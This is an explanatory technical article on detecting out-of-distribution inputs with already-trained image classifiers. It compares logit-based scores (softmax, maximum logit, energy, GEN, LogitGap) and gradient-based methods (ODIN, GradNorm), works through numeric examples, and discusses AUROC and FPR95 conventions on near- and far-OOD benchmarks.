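# Out-of-distribution detection with pretrained classifiers: logits, penultimate features and the difficulty of near-distribution inputs

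## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that is already trained?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture shows something not on the list. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. If the classifier can't reject inputs, it labels each selfie as a dish. An OOD detector adds a check that can overrule the label and pass the picture to a person.

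Classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar inputs because ordinary training assumes that every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data and belong to one of the same classes. Researchers call this the closed-world or closed-set assumption. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a model trained on cats and dogs, for which no other classes exist. Statisticians were working on detecting novel data well before deep learning, and Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, trace the idea to work by Bishop in 1994. Modern research begins with Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who asked in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* whether the output of an ordinary trained network already contains enough information to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar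 ones.

### From the picture to the label

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat, dog, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A new photograph of the same kind that shows one of these ten classes is in-distribution (ID) for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

The network passes a picture through a long series of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Just before the end stands a vector of activations, the penultimate features, usually a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Call it $h$. The last linear layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes

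$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k .$$

These ten raw class scores are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} ,$$

and the class with the largest probability becomes the label.

The formula assigns all of the probability to known classes, because the ten probabilities always add up to one. An even spread of 10% per class would do little harm for an unfamiliar picture, but it requires ten almost equal logits, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the network to produce them for pictures outside the known classes. The exponential also turns small leads in the logits into large leads in probability. If one logit is 4 and the other nine are 0, the leading class gets 86%, and if the 4 becomes a 6, it gets 98%. Because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, a picture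 with one logit at −6 and nine at −10 also gets 86% for its leading class, even though the evidence for every class is weak.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the top probability averaged 91%, which is far too high as a measure of confidence. Yet in a random pair of one correctly classified digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time. The top probability is therefore still useful for detection, which depends only on how inputs are ranked.

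### Scores, thresholds and the case for leaving the network alone

A detector computes a number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, gives the rule that an input $x$ is flagged as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and accepted otherwise, where $S$ is the score and $\lambda$ the threshold. The score need not be a probability or stay within any range. Some methods give unfamiliar inputs low scores, which can be multiplied by −1 to fit the rule. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, since a low maximum suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Other scores use the logits, the penultimate features, or the way the output responds to small changes in the picture. To set the threshold, an operator can run held-out ID pictures through the network and pick the value at which,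 say, 95% of them are accepted.

Scoring rules of this kind, added to a finished classifier, are called post-hoc detectors. Yang and colleagues point out that retraining a large production model can cost more than its owner will pay, and a post-hoc detector avoids that cost. Because the trained weights don't change, the classifier can keep giving the same labels with the same accuracy, although the detector may separately flag some ID images by mistake. The operator also doesn't have to collect examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance, which could never cover everything the classifier hasn't learned.

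The last of these advantages is limited, because many post-hoc detectors have settings that somebody has to choose. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing them with the same OOD images used in the test. Their benchmark sets aside separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test, but this still requires some OOD data beforehand.

Post-hoc detection also limits the detector to information that the network computes. Training for classification favors features that separate the known classes from one another. The penultimate features may therefore contain no information about a property that all ten classes share, or one that varies freely within each class, even if that property would distinguish an unfamiliar input.

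OOD detection overlaps with three other fields. Open-set recognition addresses the same problem for classifiers, but its benchmarks usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD benchmarks add other datasets. Anomaly detection treats the normal data as one group and does not have to sort it into classes. Outlier exposure trains the network with a set of OOD examples. Yang and colleagues judge that it can perform much better, but that its results depend on how closely those examples match the OOD inputs the network later receives.

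### What changed, and by how much

An input can differ from the training data in what it shows (semantic shift) or in how it looks (covariate shift). Semantic shift occurs when a CIFAR-10 classifier receives an image of an apple or a mountain. Covariate shift changes the appearance of a known class but not its label, as with a blurred dog, or a drawing of a dog when the training set had photographs. Yang and colleagues formalize this by treating a dataset as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ but not the set of labels, while semantic shift changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$.

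Most of the literature reserves the term OOD for semantic shift, in which an input shows none of the training classes. Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued for this focus in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They wanted detectors to flag new kinds of object, but not a different camera or heavier image compression, because a useful classifier should cope with those changes and flagging them would interfere with its use. What counts as semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should just recognise the bed.

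Researchers use the term differently, though. Valdenegro-Toro also counts a dog breed missing from the training photographs as OOD. Yang and colleagues accept that caution may justify a medical imaging system refusing any input that departs from its training data, whatever the label. Flagging a drawing of a dog is therefore a success under one definition and a false alarm under another, so it helps to check which definition applies before comparing two detectors.

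OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. CIFAR-100 is a sister dataset of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, none of which is among CIFAR-10's ten. Its images also show particular objects in much the same style, and some of its classes are similar to CIFAR-10 classes. Leopards, for example, look somewhat like cats. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues therefore use CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, meaning OOD inputs that resemble the training classes in content and style. Their far-OOD data, which clearly lack this resemblance, include the Street View House Numbers, a set of digits cropped from street photographs. Digits differ from animals and vehicles in meaning, and the images also differ in low-level statistics such as colour and texture, so a detector can use both kinds of difference.

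Zhang and colleagues credit this division to Ahmed and Courville, whose paper gave the reason for it but not the names. Ahmed and Courville suspected that the test sets then in use were too easy. They fitted a simple statistical model to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, with no representation of objects. They measured it by average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct as the threshold varies. Guessing scores roughly the share of unfamiliar pictures in the test. The pixel model scored above 96 out of 100 on four of five standard test sets. When they instead held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated it as unfamiliar, the model averaged 11.17, where guessing would score about 10. A detector could therefore score highly on the older tests without recognising what the pictures showed.

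*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms near OOD, where the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are "meaningfully similar", and far OOD, where they are unrelated. Winkens and colleagues thought the near case was more common in practice. A system that reads medical images will often receive scans of a patient with an unusual combination of diseases, and much less often images from a completely broken sensor.

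Winkens and colleagues also treated nearness as a matter of degree and measured it. They trained classifiers on the familiar and unfamiliar classes together, showed them new pictures from an unfamiliar class, and took the logarithm of the average probability that the classifiers assigned to the familiar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34, which means oak trees are much less likely to be confused with a familiar class, though both are CIFAR-100 classes. Winkens and colleagues therefore label this pair of datasets "near & far", whereas Zhang and colleagues classify all of CIFAR-100 as near. Benchmark scores for near-OOD inputs depend on such choices.

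### How to read the scores

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

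Winkens and colleagues list AUROCs for two detectors applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first uses the softmax output and scored 89.9% against images of house numbers and 86.4% against CIFAR-100. The second measures, at several layers of the network, how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each training class, and it needs labelled OOD data for tuning. It reached 99.1% against house numbers, the far case, but only 88.2% against CIFAR-100, the near case. With training on CIFAR-100 and testing against CIFAR-10, a pair that they class as near throughout, the first detector scored 77.1% and the second 77.5%.

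Papers disagree about which class to call positive, and the choice changes FPR95. Yang and colleagues call normal inputs positive when they explain AUROC, and under that convention FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted, as above. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive. Taken literally, their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

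The two conventions for FPR95 can give very different values. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 43% of OOD inputs, while one that catches 95% of OOD inputs also flags 90% of ID inputs. Either figure could be reported as the detector's FPR95. AUROC is 81% under both conventions because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the positive and negative classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

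Neither number reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other, and Ahmed and Courville declined to report it for that reason, calling such scores optimistic. This matters in practice. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 (1%) are OOD. Its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and its FPR95, here the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted, is 65%.

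| | Pictures | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 530 | 9,470 |

Of the 530 flagged pictures, 35 are OOD, or about 7%, so a reviewer looks at roughly fifteen pictures to find each one. That is still better than picking pictures at random, which would find one in a hundred. The other 65 OOD pictures are accepted with a confident-looking label, so the share of OOD pictures falls only from 1% of all pictures to 0.7% of those accepted.

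An FPR95 of 65% is slightly worse than usual for a near-OOD test. *RankOOD* (2025), a paper on training classifiers with class rankings, reports near-OOD FPR95s for the maximum softmax probability of 48% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a set of 200 classes of larger photographs. The matching AUROCs look respectable at 88%, 80% and 83%. With an FPR95 of 55%, the detector in the example would catch 45 OOD pictures instead of 35, and about 8% of the pictures it flagged would be OOD.

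Even if a detector caught all 100 OOD pictures, only 17% of its flags would be correct, because at this threshold it would also flag 495 ID pictures. Loosening the threshold to accept 99% of ID inputs would reduce the false alarms to 99, but it would also let more OOD pictures through whenever ID and OOD scores overlap. The share of correct flags depends just as much on how common OOD inputs are. If one picture in ten were OOD, the original detector at its original threshold would raise 350 correct flags and 450 false ones, so about 44% would be correct, while its AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same.

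## What can be read from the logits alone?

The detectors that need the least computation use only the logits, and they differ in how they turn these class scores into one number. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (12, 8, 8) for picture A, (6, 2, 2) for picture B and (12, 12, 2) for picture C. A is an ordinary picture of the first class. B has the same gaps between its logits, but each logit is six lower, so the evidence for every class is weaker. C shows a known object for which two labels are equally right, as can happen when the classes include both laptops and notebook computers. A detector should accept A and C and rate B as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

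### The top probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, because, empirically, trained networks tend to give a higher top probability when they are correct than when they are wrong or the input is unfamiliar. With photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, the score reached an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. It did much worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal, AUROC was 80% on words from tweets but only 61% on words from weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The top probability on the weblogs averaged 93%.

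The same score also separated the classifiers' correct predictions from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. A low top probability can therefore mean that a picture is unfamiliar, or only that it is ambiguous between two classes the classifier has learned. In the example, A and B both get 0.965 and C gets 0.5, so the score flags the wrong picture. It can't separate A from B, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^c$, which cancels.

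Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

ODIN, the method of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), combines a high temperature with a small change to the input. The label stays the same at any temperature, but the ranking of pictures can change. At $T = 20$, C scores 0.384 and A 0.379, so C now looks slightly more familiar than A. At $T = 1$ the exponential gives most of the weight to the closest rival class. At high temperatures $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and for $K$ classes the top probability becomes approximately

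$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. The score then measures how far the winner stands above the average class. A and B remain tied at every temperature, because their gaps are identical.

### Many similar classes

Pictures like C become more common as the number of classes grows. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ImageNet-1K, a dataset with 1,000 classes, many of which look alike. Softmax spreads the probability over the similar classes, so a familiar picture can get a low top probability just because its exact class is hard to determine. The paper proposes using the maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, as the score instead. A and C then score 12, and B scores 6.

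The benefit depended heavily on the data. With CIFAR-10, whose classes overlap little, average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With a classifier of 365 scene types, it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. More than half of that gain came from one test set of computer-generated blobs, on which AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. AUROC rose from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types missing from the training classes, which was the closest of these tests to near-OOD detection.

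The evidence for the maximum logit is clearest for networks that can give one image several labels. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes containing many labelled objects, it reached an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying softmax to the logits lowered this by 19.6 points. The average of all logits reached only 55.5%, little better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues also labelled street scenes pixel by pixel. Softmax confidence drops at the border between two objects, but the largest logit can stay level as one class replaces the other, which may explain why the maximum logit produced fewer false alarms there.

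They also tried a method that keeps softmax and learns what its output usually looks like. KL-matching takes the validation pictures that the network assigns to class $k$ and averages their softmax outputs into a template $d_k$. It needs no labels for these pictures. The OOD score of a new picture is its divergence from the closest template,

$$\min_k \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}} .$$

If laptops usually produce probabilities near (0.5, 0.5, 0), picture C matches a template and is accepted as in-distribution. A and B still get the same score because their softmax outputs are identical. Template matching had a mean AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet-1K, against 87.2% for the maximum logit, and both scored 85.8% on the scene classifier. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that the computation needed to compare every output with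 every template grows with the square of the number of classes. This is manageable for 1,000 classes but prohibitive for tens of thousands.

### Energy

The maximum logit ignores every class but one. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses them all. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

a quantity named after its counterpart in physics, and treat high energy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Its negative, the log-sum-exp of the logits, is 12.04 for A, 6.04 for B and 12.69 for C. It always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, so the two scores often agree.

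The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp:

$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} .$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, and the subtraction removes what they have in common. It leaves −0.04 for both A (12 − 12.04) and B (6 − 6.04). In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

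Replacing the top probability with energy cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33% on six test sets, none of them near-OOD. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, so the gain was mostly at one threshold rather than in the ranking as a whole. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell from 80% to 74% and AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

The energy score can also include a temperature, as $T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. Raising $T$ from 1 towards 1,000 made detection worse, probably because the score approaches the mean logit plus a constant as $T$ grows, and the mean logit was nearly useless in the MS-COCO test. As $T$ approaches zero, the score approaches the maximum logit.

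### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for their score, which they call "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Density here means how likely the training distribution is to produce inputs like $x$. The idea goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They read the logit of class $y$ as an unnormalised log probability of seeing input $x$ together with label $y$. Summing over the labels gives

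$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is an unknown constant that is the same for every input. Under this reading, log-sum-exp is the log density plus a constant, and a threshold on it flags the rarest inputs.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that this interpretation is correct. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to all the logits of an input leaves the class probabilities unchanged, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) also notes. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for the original network and the shifted one, although their energies may rank inputs quite differently. Grathwohl and colleagues knew this and trained their model with an additional term that fits $p(x)$.

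*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives a counterexample to the idea that the log-sum-exp of a classifier's logits must track the log density of its inputs. Two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line, with means $\mu_1 = 2$ and $\mu_2 = -2$ and variance 1. The logits $-\tfrac12(x-\mu_k)^2$ give the correct class probabilities, and their log-sum-exp matches the log density up to a constant. The logits $\mu_k x - \tfrac12\mu_k^2$, which a linear last layer can compute, give the same probabilities because both are larger by $\tfrac12 x^2$. But their log-sum-exp is about 2 at the centre of a class and 18 at $x = 10$, far outside both classes, so a detector using it would rate the remote point as more familiar.

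Experiments also make density an unlikely explanation for energy's success. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier to model density as well, and used its log density as a score. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, AUROC was 67% against both house numbers and CIFAR-100. The same model's maximum softmax probability reached 89% against house numbers and 87% against CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues got 91% and 87% using energy from an ordinary classifier, which had not been trained to model density.

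A more modest explanation is that training tends to raise the log-sum-exp of the training inputs. If the logits could move freely, each training step would raise the correct class's logit and lower the others by the same total. Log-sum-exp depends mostly on the largest logit, so it would rise whenever that logit already belonged to the correct class. This makes high values on familiar pictures plausible but doesn't guarantee lower values on unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with OOD examples to enforce a difference between the two. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of such tuning is equivalent to a classifier separating the training data from those particular examples, which again is not a density.

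### What the size of a logit carries

The last layer's formula for a logit can be rewritten with lengths and an angle:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the penultimate features $h$ and the weights $w_k$ of class $k$. A large logit usually means that the picture activates the features strongly and in a pattern typical of the class. Softmax discards any part of this signal that raises all the logits equally.

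How much the size of the logits reveals depends on training. With ordinary one-hot labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, makes the ideal gap finite by moving a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the ideal gap is $\log 91$, or about 4.5. Doubling the smoothing reduces it to about 3.7. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) describes this bounded target, which penalises a network for exceeding the ideal gap even on its clearest images.

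Two classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how well the same logit score detects OOD inputs. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved accuracy but worsened OOD detection at every strength tested, with stronger smoothing doing more damage. One explanation it offers is that smoothing trains the network to give slightly less confident outputs on familiar images, while a detector needs low confidence to flag unfamiliar ones. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) describes a second mechanism in a related task, where a classifier withholds doubtful predictions. Smoothing holds down the largest logit less when the prediction is wrong, which makes errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions. Whether this also explains the damage to OOD detection is not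 yet known.

### Using more of the list

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, returned to the probabilities, partly because the owner of a commercial classifier may reveal nothing else. Their generalized entropy is

$$G_\gamma(p) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1 - p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where $p_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th largest probability and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Training pushes predictions towards one class at 100% and the rest at zero, and the formula magnifies small departures from that ideal. With the recommended $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.1% contributes 0.50, more than half of the most that any class can contribute. In ordinary entropy it would contribute about 2% of the maximum. The same sensitivity would let hundreds of negligible classes swamp the sum, so GEN counts only the top $M$.

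Averaged over six ImageNet-1K classifiers, GEN's AUROC was at least 3.5 points higher than the other post-hoc methods' in the comparison. On one of the six, a Swin transformer, GEN had a higher AUROC than energy on all four test sets. But its FPR95 was worse on ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fool classifiers, at 54% against energy's 46%.

The best choice among the older scores also varies with the network. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, trace this to the logits below the top one. For a given maximum logit, high values elsewhere in the list lower the softmax score and raise the energy score, while the maximum logit score ignores them. Each treatment came out best on one of three ImageNet-1K networks (FPR95 in %, lower is better):

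| Network | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | **77.8** | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0 | 66.4 | **64.3** |
| Swin | 54.2 | **47.9** | 48.7 |

Their method, ATLI, chooses the treatment for each network. It sorts the logits of each picture and standardises every rank using the training data, so that the second-largest logit, for example, is compared with typical second-largest logits. It then looks for ranks that separate training pictures from artificial OOD examples. Half of these examples are equal blends of two training pictures from different classes, and the other half are unlikely feature vectors drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the training features. The score is the maximum logit plus the average of the selected ranks, each with a plus or minus sign. Over six networks, this lowered FPR95 by 6.7 points compared with the maximum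 logit alone. ATLI needs training pictures and features for setup but uses only logits afterwards.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a simpler rule. They observed that familiar pictures tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits, while the mean over all classes is often similar for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Their score, LogitGap, is the average lead of the top logit over the next ones:

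$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\bigl(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\bigr).$$

The default $N$ is 20% of the number of classes, because logits far down the list add mostly noise. With all three classes included, the example pictures score as follows:

| Score | A (12, 8, 8) | B (6, 2, 2) | C (12, 12, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.500 |
| Maximum softmax probability, $T = 20$ | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.384 |
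| Maximum logit | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Log-sum-exp (negative energy) | 12.04 | 6.04 | 12.69 |
| Generalized entropy, $\gamma = 0.1$ (high = unfamiliar) | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| LogitGap | 4 | 4 | 5 |

LogitGap accepts C but can't separate A from B, since it too depends only on gaps. Liang and colleagues prove that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than the softmax score does, provided the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for ImageNet-1K. At such temperatures, the softmax score ranks pictures almost exactly by the top logit's lead over the mean logit, which is LogitGap with all classes included. The theorem doesn't cover softmax at its usual temperature of 1, where the case for LogitGap rests on experiments.

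In those experiments, Liang and colleagues applied the scores to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, whose logits measure how well a picture fits each class name. With the ImageNet-1K classes and three OOD test sets, LogitGap averaged an AUROC of 79.2%, against 77.2% for the softmax score, 77.0% for the maximum logit and 74.8% for energy. LogitGap's FPR95 was still 75%. Ignoring the overall size of the logits evidently did not hurt detection here.

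The improvement was smaller on a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier. With CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, LogitGap, from 2025, had an AUROC of 88.0%, less than one point above the 87.2% of the maximum softmax probability, from 2016. GEN also had 87.2%, and energy had 86.4%. The FPR95 figures differ more, at 49% for LogitGap, 53% for softmax and 67% for energy, but it is unclear which convention they follow. Liang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted, yet they adopt the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, who count OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

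## What do small changes to the input, and gradients, add?

The logit scores use a single pass through the network, so two pictures with identical logits always get the same score. Changing each picture slightly and measuring how the network's confidence changes may still separate them. ODIN, whose temperature scaling appeared above, introduced this idea to OOD detection in 2017.

### ODIN's push towards higher confidence

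ODIN scores a picture in four steps:

1. Run the picture through the network, divide the logits by a temperature $T$ (usually 1,000) and take the logarithm of the top softmax probability.
2. Compute the gradient of this value with respect to the input, which measures how fast it would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
3. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
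4. Run the altered picture through the network and use its top probability, at the same temperature, as the score.

The altered picture is

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\bigr).$$

The label still comes from the original picture.

For a small $\varepsilon$, a first-order expansion gives the new score:

$$\log p_{\max}(\tilde x;T) \approx \log p_{\max}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\rVert_1 ,$$

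where the norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient over all pixel values. Suppose two pictures start with the same top probability, but the norm is 300 for one and 100 for the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, their log probabilities rise by about 0.3 and 0.1, so the first picture now looks more familiar.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports that familiar pictures tended to have larger gradients than OOD pictures with the same softmax score. The expansion shows how this difference widens the gap between scores, but not why familiar pictures tend to have larger gradients.

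The high temperature also matters here because at $T = 1$, the gradient nearly vanishes when the top probability is close to 100%, where softmax is almost flat. At a high temperature, the gradient is roughly $1/T$ times that of the top logit's lead over the mean logit, so a small input change can still alter the score of an image that the classifier labels with very high confidence.

In its first results, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet CIFAR-10 classifier on crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it cut FPR95 from 82.2% to 44.3% on resized TinyImageNet pictures. But Zhang and colleagues leave the resized pictures out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect.

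ODIN's gains were much smaller on near-OOD data, even in the original experiments. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, AUROC rose from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the datasets swapped, it rose from 76.1% to 76.7%. In another test, a DenseNet was trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and the other 20 were used as OOD data. ODIN raised AUROC there from 76.6% to 77.8%. The network's outputs were very similar for an apple, from a training class, and a red pepper, from a held-out class.

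### Choosing the size of the push

The experimenters tuned ODIN's temperature and step size separately for each OOD dataset, choosing the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 of its images and testing on the rest. For the 20 held-out classes, they chose $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, which make ODIN's score almost the same as the maximum softmax probability. For photographs from other datasets, they chose $T = 1{,}000$ and steps at least ten times as large.

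The original paper argued that the choice of tuning data matters little. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on detecting resized TinyImageNet images, tuning on random noise gave the same FPR95 as tuning on TinyImageNet itself (7.5%), but tuning on crops of scene photographs gave 14.9%. The comparison included no near-OOD data, for which the best settings were very different.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to tune ODIN without OOD data. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the step size that raised the scores of held-out familiar pictures the most. This rule needs no labels, but it doesn't check whether the scores of unfamiliar pictures rise just as much. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and resized TinyImageNet pictures, ODIN tuned this way had an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 98.5% for the original version and 91.5% for plain softmax. For a CIFAR-100 classifier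 and the same pictures, the new rule did better than the original tuning, at 91.1% against 85.2%.

The second part of Generalized ODIN changes the classifier itself, so the full method is not post-hoc. Hsu and colleagues start by writing the closed-world assumption into the class probability:

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)} .$$

If an unfamiliar picture has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being an in-distribution cat, the classifier reports their quotient, 90%, for cat. To separate the two probabilities, Generalized ODIN trains a network whose logits are also quotients, $z_k = h_k(x)/g(x)$, and uses the largest $h_k$ as the score. $h_k$ is meant to behave like the numerator, the probability of an in-distribution member of class $k$, and $g$ like the denominator, the probability of being in-distribution, but the paper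 acknowledges that the structure doesn't guarantee this.

This worked very well on their CIFAR tests, with an AUROC of 99.1% in the CIFAR-10 example above. A test on DomainNet, a collection of photographs and drawings of the same classes, showed what the method was responding to. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of about half the classes (AUROC in %):

| Compared with the familiar photographs | Plain softmax | ODIN, tuned without OOD data | Generalized ODIN |
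|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | **75.1** | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | **96.9** |

Both versions of ODIN became much better at detecting a change of style and worse at detecting a new class. If OOD is defined as semantic shift, flagging more drawings of known classes only adds false alarms.

### GradNorm

ODIN uses the gradient to alter the picture and then discards it. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use the size of a gradient as the score. Their method, GradNorm, compares the softmax output with a uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference:

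$$D(u \,\Vert\, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k - \log K .$$

GradNorm then asks how strongly this divergence would respond to changes in the network's weights, and treats a strong response as a sign of a familiar input. The best version uses only the weights of the last layer. At $T = 1$, the derivative of the divergence with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. Since $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, the derivative with respect to the $i$-th weight of class $k$ is $h_i(p_k - 1/K)$. Adding up the absolute values gives

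$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \Bigl(\sum_i |h_i|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k \bigl|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\bigr|\Bigr).$$

The first factor is the size of the penultimate features, and the second measures how far the output is from uniform. GradNorm can therefore be computed without a backward pass, and it uses no information beyond the features and the logits. In the earlier example, the output factor is 1.26 for pictures A and B and 0.67 for the ambiguous picture C. If the absolute values of the features add up to 10 for A and C and to 6 for B, the scores are 12.6 for A, 7.6 for B and 6.7 for C. GradNorm can separate A from B, which softmax can't, but it still gives C a low score because C is ambiguous between two known classes.

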